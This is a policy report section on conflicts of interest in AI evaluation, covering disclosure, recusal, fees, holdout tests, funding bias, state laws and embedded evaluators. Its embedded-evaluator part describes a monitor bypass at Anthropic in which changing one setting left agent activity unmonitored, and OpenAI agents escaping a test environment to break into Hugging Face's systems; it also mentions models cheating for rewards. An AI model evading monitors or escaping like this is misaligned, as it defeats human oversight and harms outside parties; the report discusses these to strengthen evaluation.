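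Confidentiality agreements make insiders a less reliable source because people who speak may lose their work or face a lawsuit. Secrecy also limits how many people know enough to complain. If n people know about an arrangement and each has a probability p of revealing it, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 60 people know about a conflict of interest and each has a 2% chance of disclosing it, the chance that the public finds out is 70%. If a confidentiality agreement cuts each person's chance to 0.5%, the public's chance of finding out falls to 26%. If only three people know and all have signed such an agreement, it is 1.5%. These numbers are invented, and real people influence one another's decisions, but the example shows why a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

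Contracts can also hide test results. Stenstrom and colleagues found that one cloud company's terms forbid customers to benchmark its service. They published the service's score but withheld the company's name, so nobody else can repeat the test. Journalists investigate well-known companies most, so a large number of leaks about OpenAI does not show that it has more conflicts than a smaller developer or an obscure data vendor.

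### Reruns and unseen questions

Outsiders can rerun a developer's test and compare the results. Sarma and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which developers often reported scores from non-standard prompts, while outside evaluators often got substantially lower ones. A rerun can show that an advertised score is hard to reproduce, but it cannot by itself show that the developer cheated.

In the IB² experiments, the same model's scores differed for innocent reasons. It scored 26, 62 and 68 out of 100 when three cloud companies ran it. The first company's service accepted at most four images per request, although some tasks needed 13, and the second cut off long answers. Each score comes from a single run, so chance may also have affected the results. An outsider who had used only the first service might have accused the model's developer of greatly exaggerating its ability.

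Comparing a model's scores on items its developer has seen with those on a holdout set is a more direct test for memorised answers. Suppose a model solves 70% of 250 seen items and 56% of 50 unseen ones. The gap is 14 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of seen and unseen items solved, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items. The standard error is 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points. At the usual 5% threshold, a gap is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, or 14.9 points here. The observed gap is slightly smaller. The data are compatible with anything from no advantage to an advantage of almost 29 points.

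Most of the uncertainty comes from the small holdout set. In the table, the two success rates stay fixed and only the number of items changes.

| Seen items | Unseen items | Standard error | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50 | 7.6 points | 14.9 points |
| 500 | 50 | 7.3 points | 14.3 points |
| 250 | 100 | 5.7 points | 11.3 points |
| 250 | 250 | 4.3 points | 8.4 points |

Doubling the number of unseen items would make the 14-point gap statistically significant, but doubling the seen items would hardly help. With 50 unseen items, the test would miss a real 14-point advantage more than half the time. GPT-5.4 Pro's ten-point gap on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, for example, has a standard error of about 7.5 points.

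Even a significant gap between a model's scores on the two sets may arise because the unseen items are harder. An evaluator can check this by testing models from companies that have seen neither set. If those models average 61% on the items the developer saw and 53% on the holdout items, difficulty probably explains about eight points of a 14-point gap. The remaining six could easily be chance. A large difference in difficulty is less likely if the holdout items are chosen at random before the developer sees any of them.

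An evaluator who checks many models should also expect false alarms. At the 5% threshold, about one in 20 models with no real gap will show a significant one by chance, in either direction. Stenstrom and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared 11 systems in 55 pairs. Two of the four boundaries between the five tiers in their ranking disappeared once they corrected for the number of comparisons.

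The holdout test cannot detect an advantage that applies equally to both sets, such as the one a developer may gain when its data vendor also writes the benchmark. It also cannot detect that a developer funded a benchmark because its model was already good at the subject. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it receives the unseen questions during the first test, so they may no longer be unseen in the next one.

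### Whether funding predicts results

Medical researchers look for bias across a whole field by collecting many studies, sorting them by who paid, and checking whether a sponsor's product does better in the studies that sponsor funded. The best-known review of this research is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. It combined findings from 75 papers that had compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies funded in other ways.

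| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The results favoured the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| The conclusions favoured the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| The conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| The study had satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

A risk ratio compares how often something happens in two groups. With a ratio of 1.27, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would favour a product if 50 of every 100 other studies did. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first row and low for the second.

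The sponsored studies were no worse on the usual checks of research methods, and they were better at blinding, which means hiding who receives which treatment so that expectations don't affect the results. A reader who checked only the methods would have missed the pattern. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often, which suggests that some of the bias enters when researchers describe what they found. The equivalent check in AI would be to compare a developer's announcement with the full table of scores.

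Cochrane concludes that sponsorship leads to more favourable results, but the comparison shows only an association, which has more than one possible explanation. A company might test its drug against a weak competitor or leave out an unfavourable comparison. It might also fund trials mainly when a drug already looks promising, in which case some of the difference would be real.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* later found a similar pattern. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding, so favourable results were about 1.15 times as common in the first group. The reported odds ratio of 2.9 is larger because it compares odds of about 12 to 1 with odds of about 4 to 1. Every trial in this comparison had some industry funding, and trials with good results may attract more citations,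 so the comparison is weak evidence about sponsored trials in general.

*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that medical researchers can compare sponsored and unsponsored trials because most trial reports declare their funding and many trials are similar enough to combine. The papers in Cochrane's review compared more than 8,000 trials. To make similar comparisons, AI researchers would need benchmark reports that consistently state who paid. If half of the unsponsored evaluations had favourable results, a single study would need roughly 200 sponsored and 200 unsponsored evaluations to have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Cochrane found.

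A smaller study could follow one developer. If the developer's model came first on six of ten benchmarks the developer had funded and on three of ten similar ones it hadn't, that would be weak evidence of bias, because a difference at least this large in the developer's favour would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as a favourable result, since a data vendor can gain from low scores, and OpenAI could gain from GDPval even though a competitor's model won.

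### Ties that no form covers

Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators can manage financial conflicts through disclosure and recusal, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. Career hopes are also difficult to declare. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to please it long before changing jobs. A job change, such as when Scale AI's chief executive joined Meta, appears in an employment history only after it happens.

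Friendships and shared workplaces can affect judgement without anyone wanting a favour. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who forecast AI progress share social networks and incentives with AI companies, so they may make the same mistakes. The same could happen on a panel that reviews benchmark questions. If every pair of n experts has errors with correlation ρ (rho), where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the panel's average is about as reliable as that of

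n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent experts. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones. A declaration form could show that none of the ten receives money from a developer and still give a misleading impression of how much independent review took place.

The software that evaluators use can also tie them to an AI company. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of their report, which recommends testing outside the leading AI companies. Stenstrom and colleagues used OpenAI's tools to help edit a paper that ranks OpenAI's models. Human authors checked the work in both cases, and there is no sign that the tools changed any findings. Readers still have reason to want to know, because models tend to favour their own writing.

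Political and moral commitments are even harder to find, because they affect which questions seem important. Kalkar and colleagues believe that plans for independent AI testing focus too much on catastrophic risks and neglect everyday harms, such as unfair screening of job applicants. They work for organisations that evaluate AI, and two of them run a project that tests it in everyday use, so their organisations could gain work if lawmakers followed their advice. They may also be right. Someone who fears a catastrophe and someone who worries about unfair hiring would design different tests in good faith, even if nobody paid either of them.

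Experiments can reveal some of these biases without relying on people to report them. An evaluator could ask graders to score the same answers with and without the developer's name, on a scale from 1 to 7. Suppose the name raises the average score by 0.4 points among the developer's former employees and by 0.1 among other graders. The extra 0.3 would suggest that the former employees favour the company, if the groups are large enough to rule out chance. For political bias, the evaluator could give the same answers to graders with opposing views and see where their rankings differ. Neither experiment would reveal a bias in the choice of questions, because all the graders see the same ones. People with different views would have to write their own questions to detect that bias, and check whether the models still rank in the same order.

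## How conflicts of interest are managed

The mildest way to manage a conflict of interest is to disclose it to readers, which changes nobody's incentives. The strongest is to have someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluator, which would require a law. Current practice is mostly near the mild end, with evaluators and developers each writing rules for their own conduct.

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members test AI models, published minimum conditions called AEF-1. According to Adan and colleagues, an evaluator must at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally to examine its internals. It also needs enough time, enough computing power for exploratory tests, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results. The members have an interest in these conditions, which would oblige developers to give them more access.

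AEF-1 matters only once a developer has agreed to a test, and developers have kept that decision for themselves. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) quote three companies' safety policies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use outside evaluators "as appropriate", and OpenAI does so "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, uses similar wording and lists three purposes for outside assessments: confirming a company's own findings, adding an independent method and supplying extra expertise. All three are useful to the developer, but a developer that expects a bad result can decide that a test is not appropriate.

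### Disclosure and recusal

Disclosure is the mildest measure, yet evaluators often skip it. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined existing evaluation reports and found that most left out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had to the model. It proposes a standard form with six headings, including who the auditors are and what resources they had. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends publishing as much as possible by default.

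SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm, applies AEF-1 and adds rules of its own. It discloses in every public report whether the developer paid for the test, but readers still have to guess how much less to trust a paid test.

Recusal goes further because it removes the person with the conflict. According to Kalkar and colleagues, AEF-1 bars anyone from evaluating a company in which they or an immediate family member directly hold shares, so evaluators can't raise the value of their own shares by writing a favorable report. As described, the rule does not cover shares in a competitor, which might rise in value after a harsh report.

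Former and future employees need a different rule, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer would have to wait for it, and so would have less reason to favour the company now. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain from more auditing, although this rule would restrict their own careers.

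Both rules shrink the pool of evaluators. If a small organisation has six people who can test for a particular danger, but two own shares in the developer and two others left the developer last year, only two remain. Recusal also does not remove the organisation's own conflict of interest, because all its staff benefit if the developer hires it again.

### Pay and advice

SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of a test and takes no money from others, but it never accepts funding that depends on the results. Kalkar and colleagues would also apply this rule to unfavorable results, so that an evaluator earns nothing extra for finding more failures. A bonus for each fault would tempt it to report trivial ones.

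A fixed fee removes the crudest incentive, but the evaluator may still lose later work if it disappoints the developer. The expected loss from an unfavourable report is

cost of candour = (p_f − p_u) × V

where p_f is the chance of further contracts after a favourable report, p_u is the chance after an unfavourable one, and V is what those contracts are worth. Take the evaluator from the earlier example, with a fixed fee of $50,000 and hopes of four more contracts worth $200,000 in total. If an unfavourable report cuts its chance of getting them from 80% to 40%, candour costs it $80,000 on average, which is more than the fee. Neither side has broken a rule about contingent pay.

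If the evaluator also hopes to sell the developer $500,000 of advice, and its chances are the same, the cost of candour rises to $280,000. This is one argument for banning such sales. In the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues likewise want AI evaluators to sell no advice or repairs to the companies they test.

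Selling advice can also lead an evaluator to overstate problems, since it profits from fixing them. It may later have to test its own work. A ban like this would be awkward for Scale AI and other vendors that sell data to companies whose models they rank.

The ban's drawback is that the people who find a fault often know best how to fix it. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the evaluator would still describe each serious problem and the evidence that would show the company had solved it. The company would then have to work out the fix itself or hire someone else.

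### The right to publish

A developer that can veto publication of the evaluations it commissions can mislead the public even when every evaluator does its job properly. For example, if it commissions ten evaluations and blocks the four unfavourable ones, the public sees only the six favourable reports.

SecureBio sends its reports to the developer before publication so that the developer can identify confidential business information. SecureBio may then remove that information, along with details that could help someone build a weapon, but the developer cannot remove poor results. SecureBio also states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions, which is valuable because readers otherwise cannot tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing result.

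SecureBio's promise to publish leaves it some discretion, because it plans to issue separate reports "when necessary and helpful" and decides when that is. SecureBio is also describing its own conduct, though anyone can compare its published reports with those descriptions.

A developer could get around an evaluator's right to publish by withholding evidence. If it refuses access to its monitoring records, for instance, the evaluator may find no faults there only because it could not look. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want "insufficient evidence" to count as a formal result, so that a developer cannot pass by refusing access. A neutral arbitrator would settle disputes over access.

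### Tests the developer cannot see

The measures described so far restrict evaluators and limit developers' influence over them. A developer can also distort an evaluation by preparing its model for the questions.

SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely to itself, regularly compares models' results on these with results on its other tasks, and investigates mismatches. It also adds canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that help reveal whether a test has leaked. For the remaining private tasks, it withholds the solutions from developers and reports only overall scores, so a company cannot tell which tasks its model failed. Epoch's holdout for FrontierMath serves the same purpose.

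Total secrecy is harder to achieve because a developer that runs the model on its own servers receives every question. SecureBio's terms forbid companies from training on its tests, but an outsider would struggle to confirm that a company had complied. In principle, a sealed computing environment would solve this by preventing the evaluator from copying the model and the developer from reading the questions, though both sides would still have to trust whoever built it.

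Hidden questions also don't stop a developer from submitting a different model from the one it releases, as happened on Arena with Llama 4 Maverick. SecureBio tries to prevent this by asking for a version as close as possible to the product, with the same tools and safeguards. It also requests a second version without safety filters, to see what the model could do if someone got past them.

Evaluators can face blind tests too. Forensic laboratories use simulated cases to check their staff, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping such cases into AI evaluators' routine work. For example, an overseer could give an evaluator a model with a known fault and see whether the report mentions it. Project managers check raters in much the same way with calibration items, but a planted fault has a correct answer, so testing for it would penalise fewer honest differences of taste than calibration items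 do.

### When the company picks and pays

None of these measures prevents a developer from choosing the evaluator it expects to be most lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare this arrangement to the credit ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled home loans into securities to sell to investors, and paid rating agencies to grade the risk. A bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could go to another, so agencies had a reason to be lenient, and securities full of risky loans got top grades. Investors relied on those grades until the housing market collapsed.

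A developer can benefit from shopping around for an evaluator even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each of four evaluators has a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that must accept the first verdict has a 10% chance of a pass, while one that can try all four has a 34% chance of getting at least one. If the developer has to publish every attempt, readers can at least see any failures. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

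The comparison with credit ratings has limits. SecureBio sometimes works without payment, and few investors or customers yet rely on AI evaluations as heavily as bond buyers relied on credit ratings. Both differences would shrink if laws required evaluations and a poor result could delay a product worth billions.

Kalkar and colleagues look for alternatives in other industries. The table sets out six, with the weakness that matters most for AI.

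| Arrangement | Who pays | What separates payment from judgement | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US audit oversight board | Listed companies and brokers, by law | A non-profit board collects the fees and oversees auditors | Each company still hires its own auditor |
| UK "skilled person" reviews of financial firms | The firm under review | The financial regulator can order a review and appoint the reviewer | The firm sometimes appoints the reviewer |
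| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust that began with $130 million | Trustees must consent before a member's contract ends | The board depends on Meta to top up the trust |
| International Accord on clothing factories | Clothing brands, on a sliding scale | The fees go into a common budget | Brands join voluntarily |
| Health Effects Institute, on air pollution | The US environmental agency and vehicle makers | Committees independent of the sponsors evaluate the research | It still needs industry money |
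| US drug reviews | Drug companies, through fees | A government agency makes the decision | The agency relies partly on the industry's fees |

Kalkar and colleagues borrow most from the audit board, but it supports their proposal less than it seems to. Its compulsory fee pays for the supervision of auditors, but companies still pay their own auditors. Drug reviews are a closer match because companies pay for them but have no say in who reviews their products.

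Under one proposal, a law would make AI companies pay into a pooled fund. An administrator would choose and pay the evaluators without seeing their findings. Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among technically adequate bids. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but couldn't pick a replacement. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

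In the formula for the cost of candour, such a fund would make p_f and p_u equal. The developer's annoyance would no longer affect who gets the next contract, so the $80,000 loss would disappear. The evaluator would depend on the administrator instead, and companies would have a reason to lobby over how it works. Kalkar and colleagues propose barring companies and evaluators from governing the administrator and having its accounts audited each year. They acknowledge that most of the institutions in their plan do not exist yet.

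Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a voluntary AI Assessment Fund, in which developers would pool money. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. The fund could start much sooner than a mandatory one because it needs no legislation, and pooling the money would weaken any one company's hold over its evaluator. But the Forum is the companies' own association, and a company that disliked the results could presumably stop paying.

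### What the laws require

Several US states passed laws on outside evaluation in 2026. They often use the term "independent verification organisation" for a body the state has licensed or approved to assess AI systems. Most entries in this table come from Kalkar and colleagues' survey of the legislation, and the European entry comes from Charnock and colleagues.

| Rule | What it requires of evaluators | Must developers use one? |
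|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (September 2026) | Proof of expertise, independence and documented methods, to obtain a state designation | No |
| California AB 1405 (September 2026) | Registration of AI auditors with the state by 2029 | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (May 2026) | State approval, for up to five expert-led organisations in a pilot | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Competence and financial independence from the developers | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 |
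| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Adequate qualifications and independence | Yes, if the developer has signed the code |

California will check whether an evaluator is independent but does not require developers to hire one. Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor but, according to Kalkar and colleagues, names no authority to approve the auditors. A developer in Illinois could choose an organisation that California has designated, and this might become common practice, but the Illinois law as Kalkar and colleagues describe it does not require this.

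The Illinois text also makes the developer the auditor's client. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that developers "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance. A company that retains an auditor normally pays it, so "financially independent" can hardly mean that the auditor receives no money from the developer. It probably rules out investments and other business ties, but the auditor could still be influenced by the hope of being rehired the next year.

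The same section of the Illinois law requires each developer to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with that section. To the extent that this means comparing the developer with its own framework, the developer has helped write the standard.

Connecticut lets a company whose system passes use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This may persuade developers to volunteer, but it also makes a favourable verdict more valuable, which increases the pressure on the five evaluators.

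In Europe, the Code of Practice leaves much of the meaning of independence undefined. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, planned for July, on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be. Signatories were already required to use independent evaluators while the authorities were still collecting views on who qualified.

Two proposals in the US Congress would be stricter than any of the state laws. The FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by a federally licensed organisation. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act also provides for assessments twice a year. It would override some state laws and protect evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This protection could help evaluators publish unfavourable findings without fear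 of being sued by a rich developer, though it could also shield careless evaluators.

Developers try to influence these rules too. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. A company may sincerely believe that governments should focus on the worst dangers, but it also benefits from a threshold that few evaluations would reach, so legislators have good reason to seek other advice on where to set it.

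### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed to an ongoing arrangement. Two earlier trials give some idea of what this could achieve.

METR sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks in March. The employee attacked part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. One was that the monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting removed the label, so the agent's activity went unmonitored. METR considered some of the weaknesses "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems, so an outsider with ordinary access would probably have missed them.

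The second trial was an investigation of OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Their visit showed that working on site does not guarantee adequate access, since they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

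Charnock and colleagues recommend permanent assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information under narrow rules, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether a redaction affected the conclusions. If the developer refused a request for information, it would have to tell the evaluator why. Serious problems the developer left unsolved would go to its board and, in some cases, to the government.

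The September promises did not settle these terms. Kalkar and colleagues cite an October Reuters report about a dispute over what evaluators could make public, and they regard the dispute as a threat to the evaluators' independence. They also find Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" too vague. It leaves open who decides how much access is enough, and a company under investigation should not decide that alone.

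They are wary of embedding in general, because an evaluator who works in a company's offices, on its terms, may come to share its view of which risks matter. Anthropic has also formed a partnership with Accenture, a large consultancy, to build an evaluation practice. Consultancies make their money by selling advice, so the ban that Kalkar and colleagues propose would matter for this partnership. Anthropic and Accenture could address part of this concern by publishing what else each buys from the other.

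METR's discoveries are a strong argument for giving evaluators access, because the weaknesses were real and Anthropic could fix them. Kalkar and colleagues' criticism is strongest on who controls the findings. A contract that guarantees publication would address much of that criticism while preserving access. Short postings followed by a cooling-off period would reduce the risk that evaluators grow too close to their hosts.

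### Whether independence costs expertise

Developers and some evaluators can object that strict independence would exclude the people who understand the systems best. There are few qualified evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues report that many share friends, professional networks and ideas about risk with developers' staff. Charnock and colleagues think judging whether today's safety methods will work on future models takes expertise comparable to that of a developer's senior researchers. Many people with that expertise have probably worked for a developer or own shares in one.

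People who use evaluations may care more about an evaluator's competence than its independence. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey for the state of Virginia in which participants rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. An independent but unskilled evaluator could miss a dangerous fault and give the public false confidence.

The objection applies mainly to recusal and cooling-off periods, which exclude particular people. Disclosure, a fixed fee, a right to publish and secret test items can all be used without excluding knowledgeable evaluators. A hard-to-replace expert with a conflict could also answer technical questions for a team whose other members write the conclusions. This would keep most of the knowledge and limit the expert's discretion.

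Access is a harder problem because, as long as developers let evaluators in voluntarily, a strict evaluator risks losing its invitation to a more accommodating one. Adan and colleagues' study of African projects treats a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls for as long as the grant lasts, but free credits from a technology company as only partly under its control, because the company can withdraw them. By the same reasoning, an evaluator could follow every rule in AEF-1 and still depend on the developer's goodwill to repeat a test on the next model.

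A legal right of access would ease this conflict between independence and access. The developer could no longer punish a critical report by refusing the next visit, so the evaluator would have less reason to please the developer. The right would not produce more experts, so governments or charities would also have to pay for training. Until there are more experts, barring evaluators with past connections to any developer would probably leave some important tests undone.

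### The people who write guidelines and rubrics

Most of these rules cover people who test finished models. The US state laws, as Kalkar and colleagues describe them, deal with evaluators and auditors, and AEF-1 covers outside evaluations. Someone who writes OpenAI's rater guidelines, or a rubric used to train a medical chatbot, may have more influence than these testers over what the model tells its users, but none of these rules requires that person to declare an interest or step aside.

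Raters and rubric authors sign contracts, and Mercor's forbid them to use language models. Such terms protect the client, which wants human work and secrecy, rather than the public. China's safety standard comes closer to a conflict-of-interest rule because it bars raters from reviewing their own annotations. But this rule is meant to ensure careful work, and it does not require raters to disclose who else pays them.

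Forum AI relies on reputation instead. It uses no anonymous raters, and argues in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* that well-known experts will resist pressure because their reputations are at stake. This is plausible if outsiders can see which expert made which judgement. It works less well for an expert who is famous for holding a particular view, since a slanted rubric might please that expert's admirers.

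One reason to treat training more leniently than testing is that a developer may design its product as it likes. It would be excessive to make everyone who writes a guideline on emojis declare their investments. The case for a rule is stronger where users expect impartial advice. If a physician who writes the sleep rubric also takes fees from a maker of sleeping pills, the developer should know and could ask someone else to write the criteria on medication. Likewise, someone outside the company could review the guidelines that concern the company's own interests.

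Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to test a random sample of training environments (the tasks and scoring rules a model learns from) to see whether a model could earn rewards by cheating. Evaluators with the same access could also look for criteria that favour the developer. If 2% of a company's rubrics contained such criteria, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of those rubrics 87% of the time. The evaluators would have to draw the sample themselves, because the developer could leave those rubrics out.
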